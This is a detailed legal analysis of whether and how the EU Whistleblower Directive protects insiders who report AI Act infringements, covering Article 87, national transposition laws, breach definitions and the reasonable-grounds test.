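# Reporting breaches of the EU AI Act under the EU Whistleblower Directive

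## The two laws and the bodies that apply them

The EU Whistleblower Directive (*Directive (EU) 2019/1937 of the European Parliament and of the Council*, 2019) protects people who report breaches of EU law that they learned of through their work. The AI Act (*Regulation (EU) 2024/1689 of the European Parliament and of the Council*, 2024) is the EU's general law on artificial intelligence. Under Article 87 of the AI Act, the Directive has applied to people who report infringements of the Act since 2 August 2026.

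The Directive protects reports of breaches. An engineer who thinks their company's large AI model is unsafe, and wants to tell a regulator without being dismissed for it, therefore needs to know whether the company has broken a rule. If the engineer worries that thieves could copy the model because the company guards it badly, there is a breach to report, because Article 55 of the AI Act requires providers of the most capable models to secure them adequately. Santeri Koivula, a fellow at the nonprofit Future of Life Institute, and Karl Koch, founder of the AI Whistleblower Initiative, which supports insiders at AI companies, give almost this example in a guide for potential whistleblowers. But if the company has run every test and filed every document the Act demands, and the engineer still thinks nobody should release the model, there may be no breach to report, and the Directive may not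 protect the engineer, however well founded the worry.

### What the Directive covers

A directive binds the Member States to a result, and each passes its own law to achieve it, a step known as transposition. Member States had until 17 December 2021 to transpose the Whistleblower Directive, with two more years for the rule that companies with 50 to 249 workers must set up a reporting channel. In a dispute with an employer, the engineer would therefore normally rely on national legislation, such as German or Irish law. Article 25 allows Member States to be more generous than the Directive but not less. According to Koivula and Koch, every Member State had adopted a transposing law by July 2025, although the European Commission, the Union's executive, had found in 2024 that several of those laws needed improvement, including in the breaches they covered and their measures against retaliation.

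The Directive covers only certain breaches of EU law. Article 2 lists ten areas: public procurement; financial services and money laundering; product safety; transport safety; the environment; nuclear safety; food and animal welfare; public health; consumer protection; and privacy and the security of networks and information systems. It also includes breaches that harm the Union's finances and breaches of internal market rules, such as those on competition and State aid. An annex lists the individual acts. Member States may extend their national laws to further areas. Article 3 leaves some matters to other rules, including national security, classified information and the confidentiality of communications with lawyers and doctors.

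The Directive's 2019 list did not include artificial intelligence, but it covered some AI matters. For example, a worker who reported that a company had unlawfully trained a model on personal data could rely on the entry for privacy. In a statement quoted in the Law Society Gazette's *EU sets up whistleblower tool for AI Act*, the Commission said that an AI-related report may fall within the Directive if it concerns product safety, consumer protection, personal data or information security. These grounds remain useful where the AI Act has a gap or one of its duties does not yet apply.

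### Three ways to report

The engineer can report inside the company, to an authority, or to the public. The conditions are lightest for the first two.

An internal report goes to the employer. Companies with 50 or more workers must have a channel for these reports, and so must smaller ones in certain sectors, such as financial services. The company must keep the reporter's identity confidential, acknowledge the report within seven days, have an impartial person or department follow it up, and give feedback within three months of the acknowledgement. An AI company with thirty staff may have no internal channel, unless its Member State has extended the duty to smaller firms.

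An external report goes to a competent authority, a body that a Member State has designated under the Directive to receive reports. The authority must normally acknowledge the report within seven days and give feedback within three months, or six in duly justified cases. The engineer does not have to report to the company first. Article 7 tells Member States to encourage internal reporting where the company can deal with the breach effectively and the reporter sees no risk of retaliation, but Article 10 expressly allows a person to go directly to the authority. An authority that receives a report outside its competence must pass it on securely and inform the reporter. Under Article 6(4), a person who reports to an institution, body, office or agency of the Union qualifies for protection on the same conditions as a person who reports to a national authority. This matters for AI because the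 AI Office, which supervises general-purpose AI models, is part of the Commission, a Union institution.

Public disclosure means making information public, for instance through a newspaper or a post online. Article 15 protects it only in certain situations. One is that the person has already reported externally, with or without reporting internally first, and nobody took appropriate action in time. Koivula and Koch describe this condition more loosely, as a prior report made "internally or externally", but the Directive's text is narrower, and an employer's silence is not enough by itself. An engineer may also go public without reporting first if they have reasonable grounds to believe that the breach may constitute an imminent or manifest danger to the public interest, such as a risk of irreversible damage. The same applies if they have reasonable grounds to believe that an external report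 would bring retaliation, or would have little prospect of success, for example because someone may destroy the evidence or the authority is itself involved. An engineer who fears a disaster some years away would have trouble calling it imminent. Whether it could count as "manifest" is less clear, and a person who guesses wrong risks losing the Directive's protection.

### The layers of the AI Act

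The AI Act is a regulation, so it binds companies directly, without being transposed into national law. It distinguishes models, the trained components that turn inputs into outputs, from systems, the working products around them, such as chatbots or programs that rank job applications. Most of the Act concerns systems and sorts them by the risk of their use. It bans the uses in the highest risk category. The European Commission's overview page, *AI Act*, lists nine prohibited practices, among them social scoring, emotion recognition in workplaces and schools, and the untargeted scraping of images to build facial recognition databases. The next category is high-risk systems, which include software for sorting CVs, scoring exams or assessing credit, and safety components in regulated products. Their providers will have to meet requirements on matters such as risk management, data quality and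 human oversight. The Act also imposes transparency duties, such as requiring providers to mark synthetic images and text as artificial. Its duties for general-purpose models apply to the model itself, whatever anyone later builds with it, and are heavier for models with systemic risk.

National market surveillance authorities, the kind of regulators that already police product safety, enforce most of the rules on AI systems. The Commission alone enforces the rules on general-purpose models, through its AI Office. In July 2026 the European Union extended the AI Office's exclusive responsibility for certain systems. It now covers systems whose provider, or another company in the same corporate group, developed the underlying model, and systems that form part of a very large online platform or search engine. National authorities remain responsible for some systems built on a provider's or its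 group's own models, such as those used in regulated products, critical infrastructure and the administration of justice.

This division determines which regulator can act on an insider's report. If a laboratory sells a chatbot built on its own model, the AI Office will usually be responsible for both. If a firm's recruitment software runs on another company's model, a national authority is responsible for the software, while the AI Office handles any fault in the model. A national authority that has well-founded reasons to suspect an infringement within the AI Office's remit can ask it to assess the matter, and the AI Office must then state within four months whether it will use its powers.

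Those powers differ between systems and models. When the AI Office investigates a system it supervises, it can enter business premises in the Union, copy records, question staff and seal rooms. It can also impose periodic penalties of up to 5% of average daily income or turnover for each day that a company does not comply. For models, the Commission has separate powers under Articles 88 to 93 to demand documents, evaluate a model and require a provider to restrict or withdraw it. *Enforcement of the EU AI Act*, a note by the law firm Simmons & Simmons, states that fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover for infringements of the rules on models and 7% under the Act's general penalty provisions.

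### Who is a provider, and of what

Nearly all the duties that matter to an engineer at an AI company fall on the provider. Under Article 3 of the AI Act, a provider is a person or body that develops a model or system, or has someone else develop it, and places it on the market, or puts the system into service, under its own name or trademark. A company can be a provider even if it gives the model or system away.

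A general-purpose model is one that displays significant generality, can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and can form part of many different systems or applications. The large language models behind well-known chatbots are the standard example. The definition excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they are placed on the market.

The Act defines systemic risk as a risk specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models, meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The risk must have a significant impact on the Union market, either because of the models' reach or because of actual or reasonably foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must also be able to spread at scale through the products that build on the model. Because capabilities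 are hard to measure, under Article 51 a model is presumed to have them if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations, the elementary arithmetic steps of a computer. The Commission can also designate a model below that figure.

Two further terms determine when many duties begin. Placing on the market means supplying a model or system in the Union for the first time, as part of a commercial activity, for someone to distribute or use. It does not matter whether the customer pays. A company that opens paid access to its new model for European customers has placed it on the market. Putting into service applies only to systems, and the Act has no equivalent term for a model on its own. It means supplying a system to a deployer (the person or organisation that uses it under its own authority) for first use, or using it oneself in the Union for its intended purpose. A company that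 builds an AI tool for its own staff in Paris may therefore put a system into service without selling it.

### When each rule began to apply

A company cannot infringe a duty that does not yet apply to it, so the calendar limits what an insider can report as a breach. The AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, but its parts apply from different dates. Less than a week before the general date, the legislature changed the calendar through the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, which took effect on 27 July 2026. The dates are now these:

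- **2 February 2025:** the first eight prohibitions.
- **2 August 2025:** the duties on providers of general-purpose models, including the extra duties for models with systemic risk.
- **2 August 2026:** Article 87, and with it the Directive's protection for reports of AI Act infringements; the Commission's enforcement powers over models, including fines; most of the transparency duties.
- **2 December 2026:** the ban on systems that generate non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material; also the deadline for providers of generative systems already on the market before 2 August 2026 to start marking their output.
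- **2 August 2027:** the deadline for providers to bring general-purpose models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 into line with the Act.
- **2 December 2027:** the duties for high-risk uses listed in Annex III, such as recruitment, education and credit scoring.
- **2 August 2028:** the duties for high-risk AI in the regulated products that Annex I covers.

Article 87 applies from 2 August 2026. The amended text, in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 113*, sets that as the general date and lists exceptions, which include neither Article 87 nor the Commission's powers under Articles 88 to 93. The chapter on models began to apply a year earlier, but Article 101, on fines, did not apply until the general date. Providers of models therefore had binding duties for a year before the Commission could enforce them. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the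 EU AI Act* also puts the start of the model duties in August 2025 and of their enforcement in August 2026.

The Omnibus postponed the high-risk duties for Annex III uses from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and those for regulated products from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028. The legislature's reason was that technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The first recital of the Omnibus still describes the earlier timetable, under which all rules would apply by 2 August 2027. If an employee reports in December 2026 that a recruitment-software company has no risk management system, the AI Act does not yet require the company to have one, although data protection law may already cover part of the complaint.

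Some high-risk systems will remain exempt from the duties even after those dates. Under the amended Article 111, a system that was on the market or in service before the relevant date is subject to the Act's high-risk rules only if its design later changes significantly. According to the recitals of the Omnibus, if one unit was lawfully sold before that date, later units of the same type and model are also exempt as long as the design stays the same. For systems meant for public authorities, the exemption ends on 2 August 2030.

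## How Article 87 makes AI Act infringements reportable

Article 87 of the AI Act provides, in a single sentence, that the Whistleblower Directive "shall apply to the reporting of infringements of this Regulation" and to "the protection of persons reporting such infringements". Mishcon de Reya's *Article 87 Reporting of Infringements and Protection of Reporting Persons*, a law firm's copy of the provision, includes recital 172, the part of the preamble that explains it. According to the recital, people who report infringements of the Act "should be protected under the Union law", and the Directive "should therefore apply".

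Article 87 covers infringements of the whole Act, so it applies to a report about a badly secured general-purpose model as well as one about a banned emotion-recognition tool. The Act relies on the Directive to define a protected report and to give a dismissed employee a remedy, and the Directive relies in turn on national law. Whether an engineer can use Article 87 against an employer therefore depends on how well the Act, the Directive and national law work together.

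### The list that the AI Act did not amend

In the ten areas of law in Article 2(1)(a), the Directive covers only breaches that fall within the scope of the Union acts listed in its Annex. If the legislature replaces a listed act, the reference automatically passes to the new one. This does not bring in wholly new laws, so under the Directive's preamble the legislature should consider whether to add each new relevant act to the Annex when adopting it.

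The EU legislature has amended the Whistleblower Directive several times. The Bundesgesetzblatt's *Gesetz zur Durchführung der Verordnung über künstliche Intelligenz* (2026), Germany's statute implementing the AI Act, ends with a list of the EU acts it cites and their full titles. An EU act's title conventionally names the laws it amends, and the titles of the 2020 Regulation on crowdfunding and the 2023 Regulation on crypto-assets both name the Whistleblower Directive. The list also shows that the Directive was last amended by Directive (EU) 2024/1760, on the duty of large companies to look for human rights and environmental harm in their supply chains. That directive and the AI Act are both dated 13 June 2024.

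The AI Act's title names nine laws that it amends, on subjects such as civil aviation, farm vehicles and railways, but not the Whistleblower Directive. One of the nine is Directive (EU) 2020/1828, which lets consumer organisations bring collective actions over infringements of the acts listed in its annex. Article 110 of the AI Act adds the Act to that annex. The drafters did not amend the Whistleblower Directive in the same way, whether by choice or by oversight. The legislature could have done so in the Digital Omnibus of July 2026, but the title in the Amtsblatt der Europäischen Union's *Digital-Omnibus-Verordnung zur KI* (2026), the German edition of the Official Journal, names only the AI Act and the Regulations on aviation safety and on machinery as amended laws.

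The Digital Markets Act, the 2022 regulation that restrains the largest online platforms, both applies the Directive to reports of breaches and adds itself to the Directive's Annex. Article 43 does the first in almost the same words as Article 87 of the AI Act, and Article 51 does the second. Recital 103 gives legal certainty as the reason for the addition. Under that recital, it is up to Member States to reflect the change in their national laws, but the Directive covers such reports from the date the regulation starts to apply, whether or not they have done so.

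This recital supports both readings of the AI Act. It treats the sentence that applies the Directive as sufficient and the Annex entry as a clarification, which suggests that Article 87 is enough without an Annex entry. But the legislature thought in 2022 that the sentence alone left some uncertainty, and it left the same uncertainty in the AI Act. National ministries also lost the usual prompt to update their statutes, because the Annex list that those statutes copy had not changed.

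### Whether Article 87 is enough by itself

On one view, AI Act infringements have been within the Directive's scope since Article 87 began to apply. The AI Act is a regulation and applies directly, so Article 87 takes effect without action by national parliaments. Its wording sets no condition and leaves Member States no choice. EU law also allows the Directive's scope to be extended without amending its Annex, because regulations and directives have equal rank and the legislature can extend an older act through a newer one without changing the older text. Every Member State already has a transposing law with reporting channels and remedies, so on this view courts and authorities need only treat an infringement of the AI Act as one more kind of breach.

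An employer's lawyer might argue that, read literally, the Directive applies to reports of AI Act infringements but does not define those infringements as breaches. This argument is unlikely to succeed. Article 5 defines a breach by reference to the acts and areas in Article 2, and Article 2 refers to an Annex that does not mention the AI Act. But the literal reading would leave Article 87 with no effect, except where another Annex entry already covered the matter, and the Court of Justice, the Union's highest court, prefers a reading that gives a provision some effect.

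A more serious objection is that Article 87 applies a directive, and a directive cannot by itself impose obligations on a private person. The Court has held this since *Marshall* (1986), and in *Faccini Dori* (1994) it refused to relax the rule for disputes between private parties. Most AI developers are private companies. The Directive's central prohibition, in Article 19, is also addressed to governments and requires Member States to take the necessary measures to prohibit retaliation. If a company dismisses an engineer after they report an AI Act infringement, Article 19 requires the state to pass a law against retaliation, but the company has a duty only once that law exists and covers the report.

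Supporters of Article 87 can reply that it makes the Directive's text part of a regulation, at least for AI reports, and that a regulation can bind private companies. This argument is stronger for some provisions than for others. Under Article 21(2) of the Directive, for example, a person who reports in accordance with the Directive incurs no liability for breaking a duty of confidentiality if they reasonably believed the report was necessary to reveal a breach. A court could apply that rule to an engineer's non-disclosure agreement without national legislation. The ban on retaliation is harder to apply directly, because the Member State still has to choose the remedies and penalties. In *Monte Arcosu* (2001), the Court accepted that some provisions of a regulation need national measures, and that if those provisions leave the state real discretion, individuals cannot derive rights from them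 until it has acted.

Article 87 therefore probably settles the question of scope as a matter of EU law, but it does not guarantee that an employee can sue a private employer. People who work for a public body, such as a state university with an AI laboratory, are in a better position because the Court allows individuals to rely on a directive's clear and unconditional provisions against the state. For everyone else, much depends on the wording of the national statute.

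### Germany, France, Ireland and the Netherlands

Germany's Whistleblower Protection Act of 2023 (Hinweisgeberschutzgesetz) protects only reports of breaches listed in its section 2. The AI Act was not on that list before the summer of 2026, so an AI Act infringement could qualify only through another entry, for instance if it was also a crime, or if German law punished it with a fine and the rule it broke protected life, health or the rights of employees.

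The German legislature closed this gap four days before Article 87 began to apply. Article 2 of the implementing statute of 22 July 2026 inserts a new number 10 into section 2(1), covering breaches of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689. The Bundesgesetzblatt, the federal law gazette, published the statute on 28 July, and it took effect the next day.

The new whistleblower entry is not limited to AI systems, unlike most of the statute that contains it. An engineer in Munich who reports that their employer has failed to secure a model with systemic risk can therefore rely on it, even though only the Commission could penalise the failure. The entry also does not specify a version of the AI Act, whereas the statute's provisions on fines refer to the text of 13 June 2024. The natural reading is that the entry covers the Act as amended, including the ban on systems that generate non-consensual intimate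 images, although the legislature could have made this explicit.

The Bundesregierung's *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Durchführung der Verordnung (EU) 2024/1689* (2026), the bill that the federal government sent to parliament in March, describes the AI Act's rules as generally applying directly from 2 August 2026. Yet in the explanatory memorandum, the government justifies amending the German whistleblower law as a way to ensure that it covers breaches of those rules, as Article 87 requires. The government evidently thought that a directly applicable EU provision still needed a national one. In an opinion annexed to the bill, the council that reviews the costs of German legislation found no sign that the bill went beyond what EU law requires. Neither document binds a court, and a cautious ministry might amend a statute merely to avoid doubt. Still, both documents support the view that a closed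 national list of reportable breaches does not expand automatically.

A German insider also has to choose the right office. The implementing statute makes the Federal Network Agency (Bundesnetzagentur) a central point where anyone may complain about AI Act breaches. But a complaint there is not necessarily a report under the whistleblower law, which has its own external reporting offices. Koivula and Koch point insiders to the main one, at the Federal Office of Justice, which can forward information to the responsible authority and advises people, before they report, on protection against reprisals.

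France needed no such amendment. Article 6 of the Sapin II law, which parliament rewrote in 2022 to transpose the Directive, protects reports of crimes and of breaches of European Union law, statutes or regulations, among other matters. Because the article covers European Union law without listing individual acts, it covers reports of AI Act infringements whether or not the Directive's Annex mentions the Act. It also covers reports of attempts to conceal a breach.

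Ireland reaches a similar result through a broader provision. The Protected Disclosures Act 2014, as amended in 2022, covers breaches in the Directive's listed areas, but it also has an older and much wider category, which covers a failure, or likely failure, to comply with any legal obligation except those under the worker's own contract. A provider's duties under the AI Act are legal obligations, so a worker could rely on this category if a company argued that the AI Act is absent from the Annex. Irish law also designates "prescribed persons", regulators who can receive disclosures in their own field, but none existed for AI when Koivula and Koch wrote their guide in 2025. Workers could instead report to the Protected Disclosures Commissioner, who accepts external reports more generally.

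The missing Annex entry could make a practical difference in the Netherlands. The Dutch Whistleblower Protection Act of 2023 (Wet bescherming klokkenluiders) protects reports of a breach of Union law, but it defines such a breach by reference to Article 2 of the Directive. A Dutch court would have to decide whether Article 87 extends that reference. If it does not, the reporter can use the Act's other category, which includes breaches of a statutory rule where the public interest is at stake. This category additionally requires that the matter affect more than personal interests and that it either form a pattern or be serious or extensive. A laboratory that conceals a grave incident would probably meet that test, but a single late filing might not, even though it also infringes the AI Act.

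French and Irish law and the Dutch public-interest category also protect some reports of danger even when nobody has broken a rule. Of the four countries, only Germany had a list that clearly left out the AI Act. Germany was not the only European country to use a list, however. Italy's 2023 decree, for example, has an annex of EU and national acts modelled on the Directive's annex. In a country with such a list, an AI insider's protection may depend on whether the list has been updated to include the Act. Koivula and Koch warned in 2025 that implementation might lag in some Member States.

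### When the national list has no entry for the AI Act

Suppose a company dismisses an engineer for reporting an AI Act infringement, and the Member State's statute still copies the Directive's 2019 list. The engineer's best argument would be consistent interpretation. Under the Court's *Marleasing* judgment of 1990, a national court must read national law, as far as possible, in the light of a directive's wording and purpose. This duty applies even in a dispute between private parties, because the court is applying national law rather than the directive itself.

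How much consistent interpretation achieves depends on the national statute. If the statute protects reports of breaches "within the scope of the Directive", a judge can reason that Article 87 has brought the AI Act within that scope. If it defines its categories loosely, the judge can fit an AI infringement into one of them. But consistent interpretation does not require a judge to contradict the clear words of a statute, and an exhaustive list that omits the AI Act is very clear. The German statute would have been a difficult case for this reason before it was amended.

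The engineer could also ask the court to disregard the limits of the list. National courts must set aside national rules that conflict with EU law having direct effect, meaning law clear and unconditional enough for a person to rely on in court. In *Popławski* (2019), the Court of Justice confirmed that this duty does not extend to EU provisions without direct effect. The outcome would therefore depend on whether Article 87 gives the engineer a right that a court can apply, which is unsettled. If it does, the judge should ignore the restriction in the national list and apply the rest of the whistleblower statute. If it only repeats an instruction to Member States, the restriction remains. A judge who was unsure could refer the question to the Court of Justice, but that would probably take more than a year, and an engineer out of work might not be able to wait that long.

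The last option is to sue the state. Since *Francovich* (1991), individuals have been able to claim damages from a Member State that fails to implement EU law properly. They must show that the rule was meant to give them rights, that the state's breach was sufficiently serious, and that the breach directly caused their loss. The engineer has a good argument on the first point, because recital 172 describes the purpose of Article 87 as the protection of whistleblowers. The seriousness of the breach would be more open to dispute. The Regulation on crypto-assets gave Member States until 30 December 2024 to adapt their whistleblower laws, while the AI Act sets no such date and does not change the Annex. A government could argue that it therefore had reason to think no further legislation was needed. The engineer could answer that Article 87 is short and plain, and that Germany understood it in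 time. A successful claim would bring compensation from the state but would not restore the engineer's job.

### Faults in the national laws

A Member State may also have transposed the Directive's existing scope badly. The European Commission's report *implementation and application of Directive (EU) 2019/1937* (2024) examined transposition across the Member States, and its findings on scope appear in EU Monitor's *Annexes to COM(2024)269* (2024). Some national laws referred only to the Directive as a whole and did not list the areas in Article 2, and the Commission found this too uncertain. One Member State protected reports in those areas only if the person made them to protect the public interest. Roughly half of the Member States had wrongly transposed the part of Article 2 on breaches that harm the Union's financial interests.

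A statute that simply refers to the Directive, an approach the Commission has criticised, is a poor guide for workers because they have to look up what the Directive covers. But it may cover AI Act infringements more easily than a statute with a complete list, because a court can read the reference as including whatever the Directive now applies to. A national legislature that followed the Commission's preferred method and wrote a complete list in 2022 may therefore have more updating to do in 2026.

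On 6 March 2025 the Court of Justice ordered five states to pay lump sums for failing to transpose the Directive on time: Czechia, Estonia, Germany, Hungary and Luxembourg. The sums ranged from €375,000 for Luxembourg to €34 million for Germany. The judgments show that the Commission will enforce the Directive, and they may help to explain why Germany did not delay the AI amendment beyond August. However, they did not decide how a later regulation can extend the Directive's scope.

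The Commission is now evaluating the whole Directive. Article 27 required it to report by 17 December 2025 on how the Directive has worked, and to consider whether to extend it to further Union acts. The evaluation was still in progress on 27 November 2026, according to *V Bruslju o izvajanju evropske direktive o zaščiti prijaviteljev*, a notice of that date from Slovenia's anti-corruption commission, Komisija za preprečevanje korupcije. Experts from all 27 Member States met in Brussels that day, with an agenda that included the preliminary findings of a supporting study and national statistics for 2024 and 2025. The evaluation would be a natural occasion to propose adding the AI Act to the Annex. Even if the Commission did so at once, Parliament and the Council would still have to agree, and Member States would need time to change their laws.

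### AI concerns that the older entries cover

In the meantime, an insider can often describe the same facts as a breach of an older law already in the Annex. This avoids the doubts about Article 87, because national statutes should have covered those older laws since they transposed the Directive. The Commission has named four areas as relevant to AI, and each covers part of what an AI company does.

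**Product safety.** The Annex covers the general law on the safety of consumer products and the EU's rules for particular goods, including toys, machinery, radio equipment and medical devices. If a manufacturer hides test results showing that its diagnostic software misses tumours, an employee can report a breach of the medical device rules without waiting until August 2028, when the AI Act's high-risk duties begin for AI in such products. The entry is much less useful for a general-purpose model that customers reach over the internet, because the model alone is not one of these goods. The Annex identifies the product laws through two lists in the EU's market surveillance Regulation. The AI Act did not amend either list to include itself, so the product safety entry does not indirectly cover the whole Act.

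**Data protection.** The General Data Protection Regulation covers more than training data. It applies if a chatbot company lets staff read users' private conversations without a lawful basis, or fails to notify the authorities of a leak as the law requires. It also obliges companies to keep personal data secure. If thieves copied a laboratory's model, a breach of this duty would depend on whether they also obtained personal data, such as user records on the same servers. The model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, are generally not personal data, but they might be if the model can reproduce people's details from its training set.

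**Network and information security.** The Annex names the EU's first cybersecurity directive, from 2016, but this is now read as a reference to its successor, Directive (EU) 2022/2555 (NIS 2), which requires certain companies to manage cyber risks and report significant incidents. NIS 2 applies to cloud services, data centres, search engines and social networks, among others, but has no separate category for AI developers. An employee of a large technology group that runs its own data centres may well have a breach to report if the group neglects the centres' security, but an employee of a laboratory that rents all its computing power might not, unless NIS 2 also covers the laboratory's own service.

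**Consumer protection.** The EU's rules on unfair commercial practices prohibit misleading claims that are likely to affect a consumer's decision to buy or use a product. If a company advertises a companion chatbot as tested for use by teenagers but has run no such tests, an employee who knows this can report it under the consumer protection entry. The rules do not protect business customers, and they do not require testing if the company makes no misleading claim or omission.

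This last limit matters most for developers of advanced models. None of the four areas requires a company to check whether its model could help someone make a biological weapon or act against its operators' instructions in dangerous ways. An insider with such a concern has to look for the duty in the AI Act itself, and so depends on Article 87 and the national law implementing it.

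## What counts as a breach and what the reporter must believe

Where national law covers the AI Act, the engineer still has to show that the report concerned a breach, or that there were good reasons to think it did. The Directive's definition of a breach covers more than illegal acts, and lawyers can reasonably disagree about how much more.

### Unlawful conduct and conduct that defeats a rule's purpose

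Article 5(1) of the EU Whistleblower Directive defines breaches as acts or omissions that either "are unlawful and relate to the Union acts and areas" within the Directive's scope (point (i)) or "defeat the object or the purpose of the rules" in those acts and areas (point (ii)).

Unlawful omissions count as breaches, which matters for AI because many of the Act's duties require a provider to act, such as by testing a model or notifying the Commission. The breach does not have to be criminal or even serious. Member States may let an authority close a case if the breach is clearly minor, but under Article 11(3) the person who reported it keeps their protection.

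However, the conduct must break a legal rule. A company does not commit a breach merely by ignoring its own safety policy or ethical charter. Blueprint for Free Speech, a group that campaigns for whistleblowers, takes the same view in its guide to the Directive. It suggests that Member States consider going beyond the Directive's requirements by protecting reports about ethics codes that have no legal status.

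The purpose limb covers conduct that complies with a rule's wording but defeats its aim. Recital 42 of the Directive calls this "abusive practices", a term defined in the Court of Justice's case law. In a leading case, *Emsland-Stärke* (2000), a German company met every formal condition for an export subsidy by exporting potato products to Switzerland, then had the goods driven straight back unaltered. The Court held that such conduct is an abuse if both the rules' purpose was not achieved, despite formal compliance, and the company intended to gain an advantage by artificially creating the required conditions.

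Article 87 of the AI Act, as Mishcon de Reya reproduces it, refers to "infringements" of the Act, not "breaches". An employer could argue that an infringement is always an unlawful act, so the purpose limb does not apply to the AI Act. This argument is weak because Article 87 applies the Directive without excluding its definitions or any other part. The German versions of both laws also use the same word, *Verstöße*, and every language version of an EU law has equal authority.

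National statutes are a bigger obstacle. The European Commission found in *Implementation and application of Directive 2019/1937* (2024) that several Member States had left the purpose limb out of their laws. Luxembourg included it, and its reporting office, the Office des signalements, tells the public that a report may concern conduct contrary to the purpose of directly applicable European law, a description that fits the AI Act. Germany's whistleblower law also has a purpose limb but, unlike the Directive's definition, describes the conduct as "abusive" (*missbräuchlich*).

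### Suspicions, likely breaches and cover-ups

The Directive protects people who report "information on breaches". Article 5(2) defines this as information, including reasonable suspicions, about actual or potential breaches that have occurred or are very likely to occur, and about attempts to conceal them. The breach may be in the organisation where the person works or has worked, or in another one they have dealt with through their work.

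An engineer can report before any damage is done. A future breach must be "very likely", not merely possible, but the harm that might follow from a breach does not have to be. Suppose the engineer thinks there is a one in fifty chance that thieves will copy the company's model. The theft is not very likely, but if the AI Act requires the company to protect the model adequately and the company has left it on a server with a shared password, the breach has already happened. People who worry about improbable disasters can therefore report much more easily when the law requires a precaution than when it only prohibits causing the disaster.

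An insider who cannot prove the original breach may still be able to report an attempt to conceal it. For example, an employee without access to a company's test results can report seeing a manager ask colleagues to delete them before an inspection.

Recital 43 extends protection to people who offer no positive evidence but raise "reasonable concerns or suspicions", and denies it to those who report "unsubstantiated rumours and hearsay" or information already fully available to the public. An engineer who hears that someone in another team thinks the safety tests were faked has only hearsay, but if they then find that the results file is older than the model it describes, they have a reasonable suspicion. The exclusion of public information should not prevent an insider from reporting that a published safety document is false, because its falsity is not public knowledge.

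According to the European Commission, several Member States also narrowed this definition by leaving out key elements such as reasonable suspicions, breaches that are very likely to occur, or attempts at concealment. In a country that left out likely breaches, an engineer who reports a week before an unlawful release may have to ask a court to interpret the national law in light of the Directive, with the difficulties already described.

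### What counts as reasonable grounds

Article 6(1) protects reporters who had reasonable grounds to believe that the information was true at the time of reporting and that it fell within the Directive's scope. Protection does not depend on the outcome of an investigation. The reporter must also have used one of the three permitted routes.

Under recital 32, a court judges the reporter's grounds in light of the circumstances and the information available to them at the time. Reporters keep their protection if they report inaccurate information by honest mistake, but not if they knowingly report false or misleading information. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2018) described the test as a safeguard against malicious or abusive reports that still protects people who make honest errors.

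Protection for reasonable beliefs about scope is especially valuable to AI insiders. Whether information falls within the Directive's scope is largely a legal question, so the Directive appears to protect reasonable mistakes about the law as well as about facts. An engineer who reasonably but wrongly thinks the AI Act requires a particular test should remain protected. What is reasonable probably depends on who is reporting, and a court could expect more of the company's head of compliance than of a machine-learning researcher who has never read the Act. Koivula and Koch advise potential whistleblowers to record facts rather than opinions and to specify which rules they think the company is violating. A report that names Article 55 is also better evidence that the reporter believed the information was within scope than a report that calls a release reckless.

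The reporter's motives are irrelevant to protection, as recital 32 of the Directive expressly states. This differs from the case law of the European Court of Human Rights, which protects whistleblowers through the right to freedom of expression. In *Guja v Moldova* (2008), that court listed six factors to weigh, including the whistleblower's good faith and the damage to the employer. Abazi, Kafteranis and Kierans point out in *Handbook on Whistleblowing Jurisprudence* that the Directive does not make protection depend on weighing the damage to the employer. An engineer who reports a breach after being passed over for promotion, or just before joining a competitor, can still qualify.

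Employers do raise motive in practice. Abazi and her co-authors describe a 2016 Irish case, decided under the country's older law, in which two managers at an ambulance company lost their jobs after reporting suspected tax wrongdoing. The company claimed that they had reported only to protect themselves from a management review. The court still ordered their contracts to continue, for purposes such as pay, until their dismissal claims were resolved. The Whistleblowing International Network (2018), an association of support groups, defended the Directive's rejection of a good-faith test, arguing that such a test "puts the whistleblower's motives on trial". The Commission found that a few Member States had nevertheless passed laws that appear to take motive into account.

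The reporter also does not have to show that the report served the public interest. Özen (2025), in *Public Interest as a Parameter for Whistleblowing*, notes that the Directive contains no such explicit condition and protects information because it relates to the matters in Article 2. This helps someone who reports a routine breach, such as a missing document.

The Court of Justice has not yet explained what "reasonable grounds" means. A national court asked it to do so in *Himov*, but Abazi and colleagues report that the Court indicated the request was manifestly inadmissible because it contained too little information. The handbook also lists no judgment on the meaning of "breach".

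### How far the purpose limb reaches

Under Article 1, the AI Act aims to improve the internal market and promote trustworthy AI, while ensuring a high level of protection of health, safety and fundamental rights against the harmful effects of AI systems. A company might release a model that its own engineers consider dangerous without breaching any specific duty. If that defeats the Act's purpose, the purpose limb would make almost any serious safety concern reportable.

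There is a good case for this wide reading. The two limbs are alternatives, so the second must cover some lawful conduct. The legislature also seems to have loosened its wording. The 2018 proposal defined "abuse of law" separately, and *European Commission*, the European Audiovisual Observatory's note on the proposal, summarises that definition in much the same terms as the present purpose limb. The final Article 5 drops the word "abuse" and does not require an intention to gain an advantage, whereas the Court required one in *Emsland-Stärke*. According to recital 42, such conduct is included so that serious harm to the public interest can be effectively detected and prevented. The Whistleblowing International Network's *WIN EU Memo 1* (2018) lists protection for disclosures of abuse that is not technically illegal among the proposal's benefits.

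The AI Act also supports this reading. Legislators cannot foresee every dangerous capability of a future model, so a list of specific duties will always have gaps. The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act*, a set of questions and answers, describes the Act's aim as ensuring that general-purpose models are safe and trustworthy. A company that knowingly releases an unsafe model defeats that aim, even if it has filed the right documents. A wide reading would also be less harsh on companies than it sounds, because classifying conduct as a breach under the Directive mainly prevents the company from punishing the person who reported it. It does not make the company liable to a fine under the AI Act.

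The objection to the wide reading is that Article 5(1)(ii) protects the object or purpose of "the rules" in the relevant acts, not of the acts as a whole. A company can defeat the purpose of a rule only if the rule applies to the situation, or would apply if the company had not arranged matters to avoid it. On this view, the provision prevents companies from circumventing duties but does not create new ones. Article 1 of the AI Act is not a rule that a provider must follow.

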